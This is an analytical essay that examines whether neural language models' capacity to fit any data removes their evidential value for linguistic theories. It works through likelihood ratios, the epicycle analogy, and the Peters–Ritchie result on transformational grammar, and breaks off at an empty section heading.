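# Whether a neural sequence model's ability to fit any data undermines its evidential value for theories of language

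## The argument and its three premises

A neural sequence model is a computer program that learns from examples to predict the next symbol in a sequence. When the symbols are pieces of text, the program is a language model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which now write fluent, grammatical prose. Linguists disagree about whether this achievement is relevant to the study of human language. According to the flexibility argument, it is not, because a neural network could have learned almost any pattern, including languages that no human could acquire, so the fact that it learned English shows nothing about English. Several linguists made versions of this argument in 2023 and 2024, some of them in reply to Piantadosi (2024), *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which had circulated since 2023 and presents the models as genuine theories of language.

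### What a neural sequence model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that linguists still use for experiments, distinguishes 50,257 of them. Given the beginning of a text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet" it might put 6 percent on "are" and 1 percent on "is", and divide the remainder among thousands of other continuations. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole string:

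p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

What the network computes depends on its parameters, the numbers that scale and combine the signals passing through it. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program then takes a stretch of real text, checks what probability the network gave the token that came next, and works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made that token more probable. It shifts every parameter a little in that direction and moves on to the next stretch. This procedure is called gradient descent, and nobody enters a rule of grammar at any point in it.

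Researchers score the result by perplexity. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, and perplexity is two raised to the average surprise. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at each step. Lower perplexity is better, but it is harder to achieve on new text than on the training text, which a model can memorize.

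Predicting text well is also not quite the same as knowing the grammar. In an example from *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old". It assigns about 2⁻⁵⁵, 64 times less, to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because its words are rarer. Experimenters therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". In the GPT-2 results that Futrell and Mahowald present, the grammatical verb was more probable with every plural subject and in 79 percent of cases with singular subjects. People asked to produce the right verb in such sentences do so about 85 percent of the time. The flexibility argument denies that this kind of fit, success on new sentences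 by measures like these, has evidential value.

### What linguists ask of a theory of language

A theory of language should describe each language correctly, separating the strings that speakers accept from those they reject, and explain why humans acquire the languages they do when countless other systems of rules are conceivable. For example, in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb agrees with "key", the head of the subject phrase, although "cabinets" is closer to the verb. A rule that the verb agrees with the nearest preceding noun would be just as easy to state, and many short sentences fit both rules. Describing English requires getting the rule right, while explaining it requires saying, among other things, why learners arrive at that rule rather than the nearest-noun rule.

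The generative tradition, which began with Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, proposes Universal Grammar, an innate endowment specific to language that limits which languages a human can acquire. On this account, children can learn from little and imperfect evidence because they have few hypotheses to choose among, and the world's languages resemble one another because they all come from the same restricted set. Hunter, in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, says the goal is a computational device that can describe all and only the languages that a typically developing child can acquire.

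Much of the dispute depends on the word "only". Generative linguists call an artificial language impossible if it breaks rules that all human languages are thought to obey. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) built one from English by placing the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. A theory of grammar that accommodates such a language fails by the generative standard, however well it describes real languages. Kallini and colleagues point out, however, that linguists have no agreed definition of which languages are impossible.

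According to usage-based accounts, the main rival to generative ones, grammar emerges from the statistics of what people say and hear. On this view, general abilities to learn and categorize explain most of what generative linguists attribute to Universal Grammar, and languages resemble one another because speakers everywhere have similar things to communicate and similar limits of memory and attention. Categories can also lack sharp boundaries, so "green tea" can be partly a phrase speakers compose from two words and partly a unit they store whole.

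Since nobody builds a grammar into a language model, its success seems at first to support usage-based theories, and Futrell and Mahowald treat it as a proof of concept for them. In a later reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they also allow that the models may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative linguists describe, which would be a striking victory for the generative school. The flexibility argument, if sound, blocks the inference from the models' success to usage-based theories, and at full strength it also blocks the inference to generative theories.

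### What the critics wrote

Futrell and Mahowald reject the argument but state it most compactly: neural sequence models "could learn to approximate anything", so any success they have with language carries no information. They compare it to the complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that let Ptolemy's astronomy reproduce any planetary path. They attribute the argument to Rawski and Baumont (2023), Moro and colleagues (2023), Chomsky (2023), Chomsky and colleagues (2023), Collins (2024) and Bolhuis and colleagues (2024), though these critics do not all make the same claim.

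Collins (2024), in *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models*, gives the purest version of the argument, which is mathematical. The paper places large language models among the universal function approximators, methods that can approximate any mathematical function as closely as desired by summing many generic ones. Older related methods include Fourier series, which sum sine waves, and Taylor expansions, which sum powers of a variable. Collins argues that the representations are arbitrary because the building blocks are generic. For example, sine waves can reproduce the outline of a face, but this gives no reason to look for sine waves in the skull.

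In the *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) write that programs like ChatGPT are "unlimited in what they can 'learn'", adding in brackets that by learning they mean memorizing. They assert, without relying on a theorem, that the programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Their larger complaint is about explanation. They think a system that can learn equally well that the earth is flat and that it is round does not grasp why things are one way and could not be another. In a podcast interview the same year, quoted by Kallini and colleagues, Chomsky said that this property "can't be modified".

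In *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) argue that some languages are impossible for humans but nothing corresponds to this in language models, which are therefore unsuitable as models of the human language faculty, especially from a neurobiological point of view. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that linguists can learn nothing about language from the models' success. Moro also signed a letter to *Nature* (2024) with Bolhuis, Crain and Fong, *Three reasons why AI doesn't model human language*. Only the third reason, that the models can produce impossible languages as well as natural ones, concerns flexibility. The same four linguists returned to the subject in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. The commentary, *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), argues explicitly that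 learning impossible languages just as well "renders LLMs uninformative about the cognitive structures children use to acquire language". This claim concerns children's minds, so it might not apply to a finding about the structure of English itself.

Rawski and Baumont made a different argument, based on the difference between prediction and explanation. As Fulton (2023) reports in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, they recalled that the Earth-centred model of the planets predicted well, whereas the Sun-centred theory "predicted worse, yet explained far more". This argument would count just as much against a rigid model that happened to predict well as against a flexible one.

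The claim that neural models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily had little experimental backing when its proponents made it. Kallini and colleagues found that the proponents cited only one experimental paper, by Mitchell and Bowers (2020). Manova, in *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, observed that neither the article by Moro, Greco and Cappa nor the *Nature* letter names a model that had produced an impossible language. Chomsky has also co-written a paper that is in tension with the *Times* essay. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) write that humans, like neural networks, can master impossible rules. They see the difference in the brain, where learning a real language activates Broca's area, a region involved in language, while learning an impossible rule activates only the areas that serve general problem-solving.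 If humans can learn impossible rules, the ability to do so does not by itself distinguish machines from people.

### The numbered argument

None of these texts sets out every step needed for the sweeping conclusion that Futrell and Mahowald report. Put together, the steps are these:

1. A neural sequence model can fit any target.
2. If a learner would fit a target whatever it was like, its fit says nothing about what the target is like.
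3. Nothing about the model is informative except that it fits.

Conclusion: the success of neural sequence models at language is no evidence for or against any theory of language.

A target is whatever pattern the learner has to reproduce, such as the probabilities with which English speakers continue their sentences. Premise 2 is the most intuitive of the three. If an examiner passes every candidate, we learn nothing about a candidate from a pass. But Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the fit is uninformative. Someone could accept both and still learn a lot from a model, for instance by examining how it computes agreement or comparing how long it takes to learn different languages. Premise 3 rules out learning from the model in these ways. The critics mostly leave this premise unstated. Collins supports it by claiming that the representations are arbitrary, and adds that universality also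 affects how much anyone can learn from the models' practical limitations.

Futrell and Mahowald dispute Premises 1 and 3. They grant that the networks could represent an enormous range of patterns, but deny that the networks therefore learn all patterns equally well. They also hold that how the networks learn and how they work internally are both worth studying. In their view, linguistic theories remain the best account of what speakers know, and language models do not replace them, but linguists can use these networks as model systems, much as biologists use laboratory animals. They present this as a middle way between dismissing the models and dismissing linguistics, though they quote a commentary in which Rawski and Heinz call their centrism "an illusion".

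### Neighbouring objections

Critics often make the flexibility argument together with other complaints, and Bolhuis and colleagues combine several of them into one case. Each complaint can be right or wrong independently of the others.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) stresses that humans acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models receive. Futrell and Mahowald concede this gap, but it concerns how efficiently a model learns and is little evidence about the range of things it can learn. A learner might need a trillion words even if it could acquire only human languages, and might need no more than a child hears even if it could acquire anything.

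Another objection is that the models are not built like brains, so linguists can learn as little from them as ornithologists can from jet engines. Bolhuis and colleagues add that one company's computing centre in Memphis reportedly needs 70 megawatts, while a human brain needs about 20 watts. Whether or not this objection is sound, it is separate from the argument about flexibility, because a model can be unlike a brain without being able to fit any data.

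The objection that language models have not really learned language is in tension with the claim that they can fit anything, since a model that can fit anything can fit English. The *Times* essay makes both claims. Chomsky and colleagues call the programs unlimited in what they can learn, but also predict that they may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate". They report no test of this prediction, and they conclude that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Bolhuis and colleagues likewise hold both that the models form no structures that determine meaning and that they learn impossible languages as well as possible ones. Quanta Magazine (2025) remarked that the charge of learning "too well" sounds contradictory at first.

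Both claims can be true if "learning" here means memorizing, as the bracketed gloss in the *Times* essay says, because a network can store any text it trains on and still get new sentences wrong. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) states that an adequate model of learning must learn neither too little nor too much, and a learner with the wrong biases could do both. This reading is coherent, but the critic must give up Premise 1 as stated. A network that systematically misreads the sentence about John has generalized in one direction when it could have generalized in another, so it does not fit every target on new data. The direction of its error is also a fact about the network that someone could study, which Premise 3 rules out.

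### Class, learner and trained network

Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "a neural sequence model", which can refer to three things. It can mean a class of networks, including every size and parameter setting. It can mean a learner, which is an architecture together with a training objective and an optimization procedure, before it has seen any data. Or it can mean a trained network, the single function that a learner arrives at from one body of data. Whether a neural sequence model can fit anything depends on which of these is meant.

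The statement is roughly right for the class. Universal approximation is a property of a class, meaning that for any target of a given kind and any error tolerance, some member approximates the target within that tolerance. "Anything" is still too strong, because no neural learner can represent a hypothesis that no computer could compute, a point on which Futrell and Mahowald agree with Rawski and Heinz. Each target and tolerance may also require a different member, perhaps a much larger one.

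The statement is false for a trained network, because its parameters are fixed once training stops and it gives every string one probability. After training on English, GPT-2 is a good or bad model of English, and it would predict a scrambled version of the language poorly. Kallini and colleagues therefore had to train new networks for each version when they compared how well GPT-2 learns a dozen or so versions of English. They trained five networks per version, each from a different random starting point.

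Premise 2 is about learners, which are the hard case. Suppose that subjects and verbs are adjacent in all the training text, as in "I saw the key to the cabinets". Two rules fit that text perfectly: the verb agrees with its subject, or the verb agrees with the nearest preceding noun or pronoun. The class of networks includes some that follow each rule, but a learner that starts from given parameter values and takes the text in a given order arrives at only one network. Futrell and Mahowald report that Ahuja and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this design and found that their language models preferred "The key to the cabinets is". If the text had come from a language with the nearest-noun rule, the training sentences would have been identical, so the same learner would have arrived at the same network and been wrong on new sentences like this one. The learner fits both languages on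 the training data but can fit at most one on new data. It favors one because of its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another that fits the training data equally well.

More varied text would distinguish the two languages, and the learner might then master either. But no learner does well on new data from every possible source. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), who are critics of language models, make this point in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that an algorithm which performs well on one type of data must perform badly on others, so nobody should be surprised when a model struggles with some artificial language. But a critic who accepts this cannot also assert Premise 1 as a claim about how learners perform on new data.

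So the premises and conclusion of the numbered argument are about different things. Premise 1 is most nearly true of the class of models, Premise 2 concerns the learner, and the success in the conclusion belongs to particular trained networks. A critic can repair the argument by claiming only that, given comparable amounts of text, the learner would come to predict new sentences equally well in the languages that some theory permits and in those it forbids. Its success with English would then be no evidence that the theory correctly separates possible languages from impossible ones. This gives "equal facility" a definite meaning that experiments can test. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than their altered versions of it, and Bowers and Mitchell reply that several of those versions were almost as easy to learn. The repaired claim also applies to only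 one learner and one contrast between languages. A learner that handled subject agreement and nearest-noun agreement equally well might still have much more difficulty with a language with scrambled word order, and its success with English would then bear on a different question.

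## When a good fit is evidence

Premise 2, that a learner's fit is uninformative if the learner would have fitted any target, applies a sound general principle about evidence. But the condition is demanding, and a model can be very flexible without meeting it.

### The likelihood ratio

Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation. How strongly E favors H over its denial depends on the likelihood ratio:

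P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The numerator is the probability of the observation if hypothesis H is true, and the denominator is its probability if H is false. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on H after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Rawski and Baumont accused Piantadosi of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if p then q" and q to p. In a postscript replying to them, Piantadosi illustrates the fallacy with swimming, which makes people wet, though a wet person may have come from the shower. Piantadosi grants that the argument from the models' success is not deductive, but answers that very little reasoning in science is. The inductive version works when the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the likelihood ratio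 measures how much more likely. Suppose that on a dry day everyone who has been swimming has wet hair, and so does one in fifty of the others. The ratio is then 50 to 1 in favor of swimming. In a downpour everyone has wet hair, so the ratio is 1 and wet hair is no evidence of swimming. According to the flexibility argument, a neural network's good fit is like wet hair in a downpour, because the network would fit the data whether or not the hypothesis were true.

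The ratio is 1 whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether or not they are high. A model that learns 60 percent of the languages a theory permits and 60 percent of those it forbids is just as uninformative about the theory as one that learns them all. But even a small difference between the probabilities can matter. Suppose a model would pass some test with probability 0.95 if a language obeys a certain rule and 0.80 if it does not. One pass favors the rule by only about 1.2 to 1, but a failure would count against it by 4 to 1, and passes on 20 such independent tests would favor it by about 31 to 1.

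The word "whatever" in Premise 2 is also ambiguous. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts Deborah Mayo's reply. Someone who averages a class's test scores is sure to get a figure that fits them, whatever the scores are, but a wrong average would not fit. The figure is therefore as well supported as a claim can be, although it comes entirely from the data it fits. It is informative about the class, even though the calculation would have produced an average for any class. Similarly, the particular network that training produced from English could be informative even if training would have succeeded on any language.

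### Flexible hypotheses and flexible instruments

Flexibility has a definite cost when the model is itself a hypothesis about the data. Imagine a linguist who checks ten constructions in a newly described language and notes for each whether the verb agrees with the head of its subject or with the nearest noun. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A restrictive theory of grammar allows only four of them and treats those four as equally likely, so it gives each a probability of 1/4. A model that is indifferent among all the patterns gives each 1/1,024. If the linguist finds one of the four, the data favor the theory by

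(1/4) / (1/1,024) = 256 to 1.

Both hypotheses allowed the result, so in a loose sense both fit it. The result favors the theory because the indifferent model spread nearly all its probability over patterns that did not occur. But any of the other 1,020 patterns would have refuted the theory.

Adjusting the flexible model after the fact does not strengthen the case for it. With its settings chosen to match the observed pattern, the model gives that pattern a probability of 1 and appears to beat the theory by 4 to 1. But the chosen setting was one of 1,024, and before the data came in it was no more credible than any other. Multiplying its prior share of 1/1,024 by a likelihood of 1 gives the same 1/1,024 as before. Colin Howson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, made the general point that a theory with its free parameter filled in is more specific than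 the theory alone, so it cannot have been more probable at the start.

The result changes if the flexible model has a soft bias, which makes some patterns less probable without excluding any. Suppose it gives half its probability to the four patterns that the theory allows, divided equally, and spreads the other half over the remaining 1,020. Each of the four now has a probability of 1/8, and the theory's advantage shrinks from 256:1 to 2:1. In general, if the model divides a share s of its probability equally among the four patterns, the theory's advantage is 1/s. At a share of 90 percent, the advantage is 1.1:1, which is negligible. Both versions of the flexible model can represent all 1,024 patterns, so how a model compares with a stricter one depends on how it distributes its probability over the patterns, not just on which patterns it can represent.

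Data from more languages would distinguish the soft bias from the hard one. If ten unrelated languages all showed permitted patterns, that result would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely under the theory as under the half-and-half model. A single well-attested exception would refute the theory but not the model. A critic who wants to show that human languages obey absolute limits therefore needs evidence from many languages, and a network's success or failure on English is a poor substitute.

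Linguists who train GPT-2 on English seldom offer it as a hypothesis about English in this sense. They use it more as an instrument, and their observation is that the training worked. A thermometer's ability to show any temperature is not a flaw, since one that could only show 20 degrees would be useless. When an instrument's success is itself the observation, the strength of the evidence depends on whether that success was to be expected anyway. The spread of the instrument's initial probabilities does not enter the calculation directly.

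Some prominent linguists did not expect neural networks to do well on language. Futrell and Mahowald recall that Berwick and colleagues doubted in 2011 that recurrent neural networks, an older type of sequence model, could ever be much more powerful than bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues, among them Chomsky and Bolhuis, held that statistical methods without certain built-in formal structures could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" If they were right, a network without such structures would be unlikely to succeed on sentences of this kind, so success counts against their claim.

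### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists had a similar dispute about their own models. Papers commonly defended a theory by showing that its curve passed close to the data, even when the theory had free parameters. These are numbers that the researcher adjusts to bring the curve closer to the data. Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a close fit alone reveals almost nothing. A reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and how likely they were in the first place.

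The last of these requirements is easy to overlook. Suppose a theory of memory can fit any curve in which people forget more as time passes, whatever the rate. The theory rules out curves in which memory improves for weeks without practice, but nobody expected such a curve. Because the theory could have fitted every plausible result, its fit is weak evidence for it. This makes the flexibility argument stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The argument applies even to a network that cannot fit everything, provided it could fit every language that some linguist seriously thought English might be. Showing that the network fails on some bizarre target would not rebut the argument.

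The variability of the data matters because a noisy result can fit theories that disagree with each other. Suppose one theory predicts that speakers choose the right verb in 75 percent of difficult sentences and another predicts 85 percent. An experimenter tests 20 sentences and finds 16 correct. That result is almost equally probable under both theories (the ratio is 0.96), so each side can report a good fit. A result of 1,700 correct out of 2,000 would overwhelmingly favor the second theory.

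Roberts and Pashler object to fits that could not plausibly have failed. They recommended that, before counting a good fit as support for a theory, researchers work out which outcomes the theory rules out and check whether plausible results would have contradicted it. They also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted Kepler as an example of good practice, because it was clear how his theory constrained the outcomes and easy to see that the data might have contradicted it.

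### Predicting and accommodating

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates data if its author used those data to build it, and predicts them otherwise. Many people feel that prediction counts for more. Patrick Maher explains why with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and is right about the first 99. Both predict heads on toss 100, but only the second person deserves much trust. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so this person is far more likely to have a reliable method than to have been lucky.

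Data used to build a theory can still support it, as Marc Lange's variation on Maher's case shows. Suppose the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The person who watched the tosses and the person who predicted them then seem about equally trustworthy when both say that toss 100 will be tails. The regularity is plain from the record, so whether someone had seen the results beforehand no longer matters much. Prediction mattered in Maher's case because it was the only sign that the sequence followed a regularity.

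Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), trace the difference to overfitting. Observations contain noise, and a curve that passes through every point fits the noise along with the pattern, so it tends to predict new points badly. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, and we have no such assurance about Annie. This difference matters only if we cannot inspect both theories and compare their merits directly.

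The direct comparison relies on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which Forster and Sober brought into the philosophical debate in 1994. Take a model with k adjustable parameters, set them to the values that fit the data best, and compute

log P(data | best-fitting version) − k.

This score estimates how well the model will predict new data from the same source. If a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −50 and a bumpy curve with ten parameters has −45, the curve fits more closely. But the line scores −52 and the curve −55, so the line will probably predict new data better.

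This formula heavily penalizes even the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. But Akaike's result assumes that the data are plentiful compared with the parameters, and the number of parameters has turned out to be a poor guide to how well large neural networks generalize. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly but still does well on new data. So neither a large number of parameters nor a perfect fit to the training text proves that a network has overfitted.

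A test on new data avoids the problem because it directly measures what Akaike's score only estimates. Pitt and Myung, writing for cognitive scientists, argue that researchers choosing between models should measure how well each model's fit generalizes. By that standard, a language model is in Penny's position when it predicts sentences that were absent from its training text. But the test is weak if those sentences are too similar to the training text, for example if each differs from a training sentence by a single noun. New data are more persuasive when they differ in kind from the old, as when a network that has seen only subjects next to their verbs must handle subjects several words away.

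### Circles upon circles

The comparison with epicycles is the most popular illustration of the flexibility argument. In ancient astronomy, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travels along a larger circle, the deferent. Astronomers needed the epicycle to explain retrograde motion, in which a planet appears to stop and move backwards against the stars for a while. When the planet is on the inner part of its epicycle, it moves against the motion of the deferent and appears from the Earth to reverse.

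The historian and philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson showed in 1960 how powerful the device becomes if the number of circles has no limit. As Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, explains, one can treat the plane as the complex numbers. A point going round a circle at a steady speed is then a·e^(ikt), where t is time, the size of a gives the radius, and k gives the speed and direction. Putting one circle on another means adding a term:

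z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt)

If the circles' speeds are whole multiples of one basic speed, their combined motion is a finite piece of a Fourier series. By a standard theorem, for any continuous closed path of finite length and any tolerance, however small, some finite number of circles stays within that tolerance of the path at every moment.

Epicycles can produce even a square orbit. The construction starts with a circle of radius 1 and adds an epicycle of radius 1/9 that turns three times as fast in the opposite direction, then one of radius 1/25 that turns five times as fast in the original direction, and so on through the odd numbers. In a true square, the middle of a side is 0.71 times as far from the center as a corner is. The plain circle gives a ratio of 1, the first epicycle lowers it to 0.80, and the second lowers it to 0.74. Hanson drew square and triangular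 orbits of this kind and reports that some historians and philosophers who saw them were incredulous.

So the mathematical half of the comparison is right. If an astronomer can add circles without limit, finding a set that matches a planet's recorded path is no evidence about the path's shape, because another set would have matched a square. The ratio is 1, and Premise 2 applies.

Ptolemy gave each planet one main epicycle. He got the rest of his accuracy by placing the Earth off-center and letting the epicycle's center move uniformly as seen from a third point, the equant. Copernicus disliked equants and replaced them with extra small circles, or epicyclets, as *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* describes. In an early sketch, he counted 34 circles in his own Sun-centered system. This history contradicts the familiar story that the old astronomers kept their system accurate for a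 thousand years by stacking epicycles. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* repeats that story to criticize transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The essay also says Newton replaced Ptolemy with hardly any gain in accuracy, which leaves out Kepler, whose elliptical orbits predicted far better than Ptolemy's or Copernicus's system.

The small number of circles matters for the analogy. Suppose that the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, at distances of 1 and 1.52. Seen from the Earth, the position of Mars is its own position minus the Earth's:

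1.52·e^(ik₁t) − e^(ik₂t)

Mars's path as seen from the Earth is roughly a deferent with one epicycle, and the epicycle corresponds to the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy gave the epicycle of Mars a radius of 39.5 on a deferent of 60, a ratio of 0.66, which is also the modern ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to that of Mars. In presenting the epicycle analogy, Futrell and Mahowald say that we learn nothing about the real nature of the planets' motion from the accuracy of epicycles. That is true if the number of epicycles is unlimited, but a single epicycle could not have fit a square orbit. Its success with Mars reflected a real fact about the solar system, although Ptolemy misidentified what was moving.

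Rawski and Baumont draw a different lesson from ancient astronomy, that a theory can predict less accurately than its rival and still explain more. According to Fulton, they also call the supposed theory inside a language model a "tool-driven kludge". They slightly understate the accuracy of Copernicus's system, which predicted about as well as Ptolemy's. Piantadosi replies that physics owes its success to testing theories against every alternative anyone can think of, and that a Bayesian comparison can account for simplicity as well as fit.

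John Worrall's account of prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, puts part of their point in terms of evidence. Retrograde motion follows from the core of Copernicus's theory, because if the Earth is a planet, it regularly overtakes others, which must then appear to move backwards. The core of Ptolemy's theory, that everything circles the Earth, does not imply retrograde motion, so Ptolemy had to add epicycles and adjust them to the observations. Retrograde motion therefore supports Copernicus's core claim directly, but supports Ptolemy's full system only if we already have some other reason to believe its core. Even so, much research has concluded that early Copernicans did not have enough evidence overall and were right by luck, as Crupi (2023) notes in *The case of early Copernicanism*.

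The success at issue for language models is success on new sentences, so fitting a curve through known positions is a bad analogy. Suppose an astronomer records a planet's position on eight successive nights and fits the positions exactly with eight circles, each making a whole number of turns in eight nights. The resulting curve repeats every eight nights, so it wrongly puts the planet on the ninth night back where it was on the first. Using enough circles guarantees a match with the recorded positions but not a correct prediction of the next one. If a network keeps predicting unseen text successfully, its ability to fit any given record cannot explain that success.

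A critic can revise the analogy to meet this objection. If the astronomer records positions at short intervals over several complete cycles of a repeating path, the circles will predict the next cycle very well, whether the path is an ellipse, a triangle or a square. Success on new data is then evidence that the path repeats, since the method would have failed on a planet that wandered at random, but it is not evidence for an ellipse over a square. Whether the same is true of neural networks depends on their inductive bias.

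### Evidence relative to a contrast

The rebuilt analogy shows that the same fit can be strong evidence on one question and worthless on another. This has happened in astronomy, where many observations of the planets are excellent evidence for Newton over Ptolemy but do not help decide between Newton and Einstein, because both theories fit them equally well. The slow turning of Mercury's orbit does favor Einstein, because general relativity accounts for the full rate of turning and Newton's mechanics does not.

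Language models give equally lopsided results. If every token of a text were drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, each would carry 15.6 bits of surprise, and no predictor could do better on average, however flexible it was. Suppose a network reaches a perplexity of 32 on 1,000 tokens of new English text, which is 5 bits per token. The network then gives the text a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, compared with about 2⁻¹⁵⁶⁰⁰ under the random source. The likelihood ratio in favor of the network over pure chance has more than 3,000 digits. This refutes the claim that the network's success carries no information, but the result matters little because no linguist ever proposed that English was random.

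The theories that linguists want to compare are harder to tell apart by how well a network fits. Suppose that on one theory, English verbs agree with the head of the subject because Universal Grammar makes children look for rules of that kind, and on another, children arrive at the rule by generalizing from what they hear. If both theories describe adults who produce the same sentences, they predict the same body of text. A network trained on that text is equally likely to succeed whichever theory is true, so the likelihood ratio between the two is exactly 1. This holds for a rigid learner as well as a flexible one.

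The ratio can differ from 1 when the theories disagree about something the network tests. A defender of Universal Grammar might add that no learner could find the rule in text without a built-in preference for rules of that kind. A network that finds the rule without such a preference is evidence against that added claim. It is not yet evidence about how children find the rule, because they might use an innate constraint that other learners don't need.

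## The same charge against transformational grammar and early connectionism

Linguists and psychologists argued about excessive flexibility long before language models existed, and critics first made the charge against Chomsky's transformational grammar. In 1973, Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved that the grammars Chomsky proposed in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) can generate any set of sentences that a computer program can list. In the 1980s, critics made a similar complaint about connectionist models, the small neural networks from which today's language models descend.

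### A grammar for every listable language

In the *Aspects* theory, phrase structure rules first build a deep structure for each sentence. Transformations then move, copy and delete parts of it to produce the sentence people hear. For example, the deep structure of "Their sitting down promises to steady the canoe" contains "their sitting down" twice, as the subject of "promises" and as the subject of "steady", and a transformation deletes the second copy.

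Deletion makes the theory powerful. As Berwick (1984) explains in *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity, and Modern Linguistic Theories*, one can test whether a string is grammatical by looking for a deep structure that yields it. If the string's length limits the size of its deep structure, a program can try every candidate and then answer yes or no. A language with such a test is called recursive. If transformations can delete unlimited amounts of material, a short string may have an enormous deep structure, and the search may never end. The program will eventually confirm every grammatical string, but it may run forever on an ungrammatical one. A language is called recursively enumerable if a program can confirm every member, whether or not it can also reject every non-member.

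Linguists had tried to limit deletion by letting a transformation delete something only if an identical copy remained or if the item belonged to a short fixed list. Peters and Ritchie showed that these limits were not enough. Stirk (1990), in *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie*, recasts the proof in linguists' terms. The proof starts from an arbitrary rewriting system, a list of rules that each replace one string of symbols with another. Such systems can generate every recursively enumerable language. It then builds a transformational grammar that generates the same sentences.

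1. Some rules shorten the string, for instance by replacing *xyz* with *xy*. Phrase structure rules may not do this, so the new grammar fills the gap with a dummy symbol and replaces *xyz* with *xyB*.
2. Further rules move each *B* to the right, past every other symbol, so that it cannot separate symbols that another rule needs to find side by side. The phrase structure rules can now produce every sentence of the original system, followed by a row of dummies.
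3. The phrase structure rules also wrap the string in nested clauses. Transformations apply to the innermost clause first and then to each larger one in turn, so a single transformation can apply many times.
4. That transformation deletes two dummies at a time from the end of a clause. One is a copy of its neighbor and the other is on the fixed list, so both deletions are legal. If there are enough clauses, all the dummies disappear, leaving a sentence of the original system. If the numbers do not match, unusable symbols remain and the result does not count as a sentence.

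The phrase structure rules in this version are themselves fairly powerful, but a second construction uses very weak ones. These rules string symbols together almost at random, and the transformations check line by line whether the result is a correct derivation. If it is, they erase everything except the last line. Nobody would propose either grammar for a real language. Stirk replies that this is irrelevant, because the limits on deletion were supposed to guarantee that every grammar obeying them was well behaved, and a single counterexample shows that they don't.

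The theory therefore has a grammar for a language whose sentences are all the strings with a prime number of words, and another for the set of computer programs that eventually stop, although no procedure can identify every program that runs forever. In *Restrictions on transformational grammars reducing the generative power*, Janssen and colleagues (1977) concluded that the system was too powerful, since not every transformational grammar is a possible grammar of a natural language. Finding a transformational grammar for English was also no evidence that human languages are transformational in any interesting sense, because one exists for any listable set of strings. Premise 2 of the flexibility argument therefore applies.

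### How generative linguists answered

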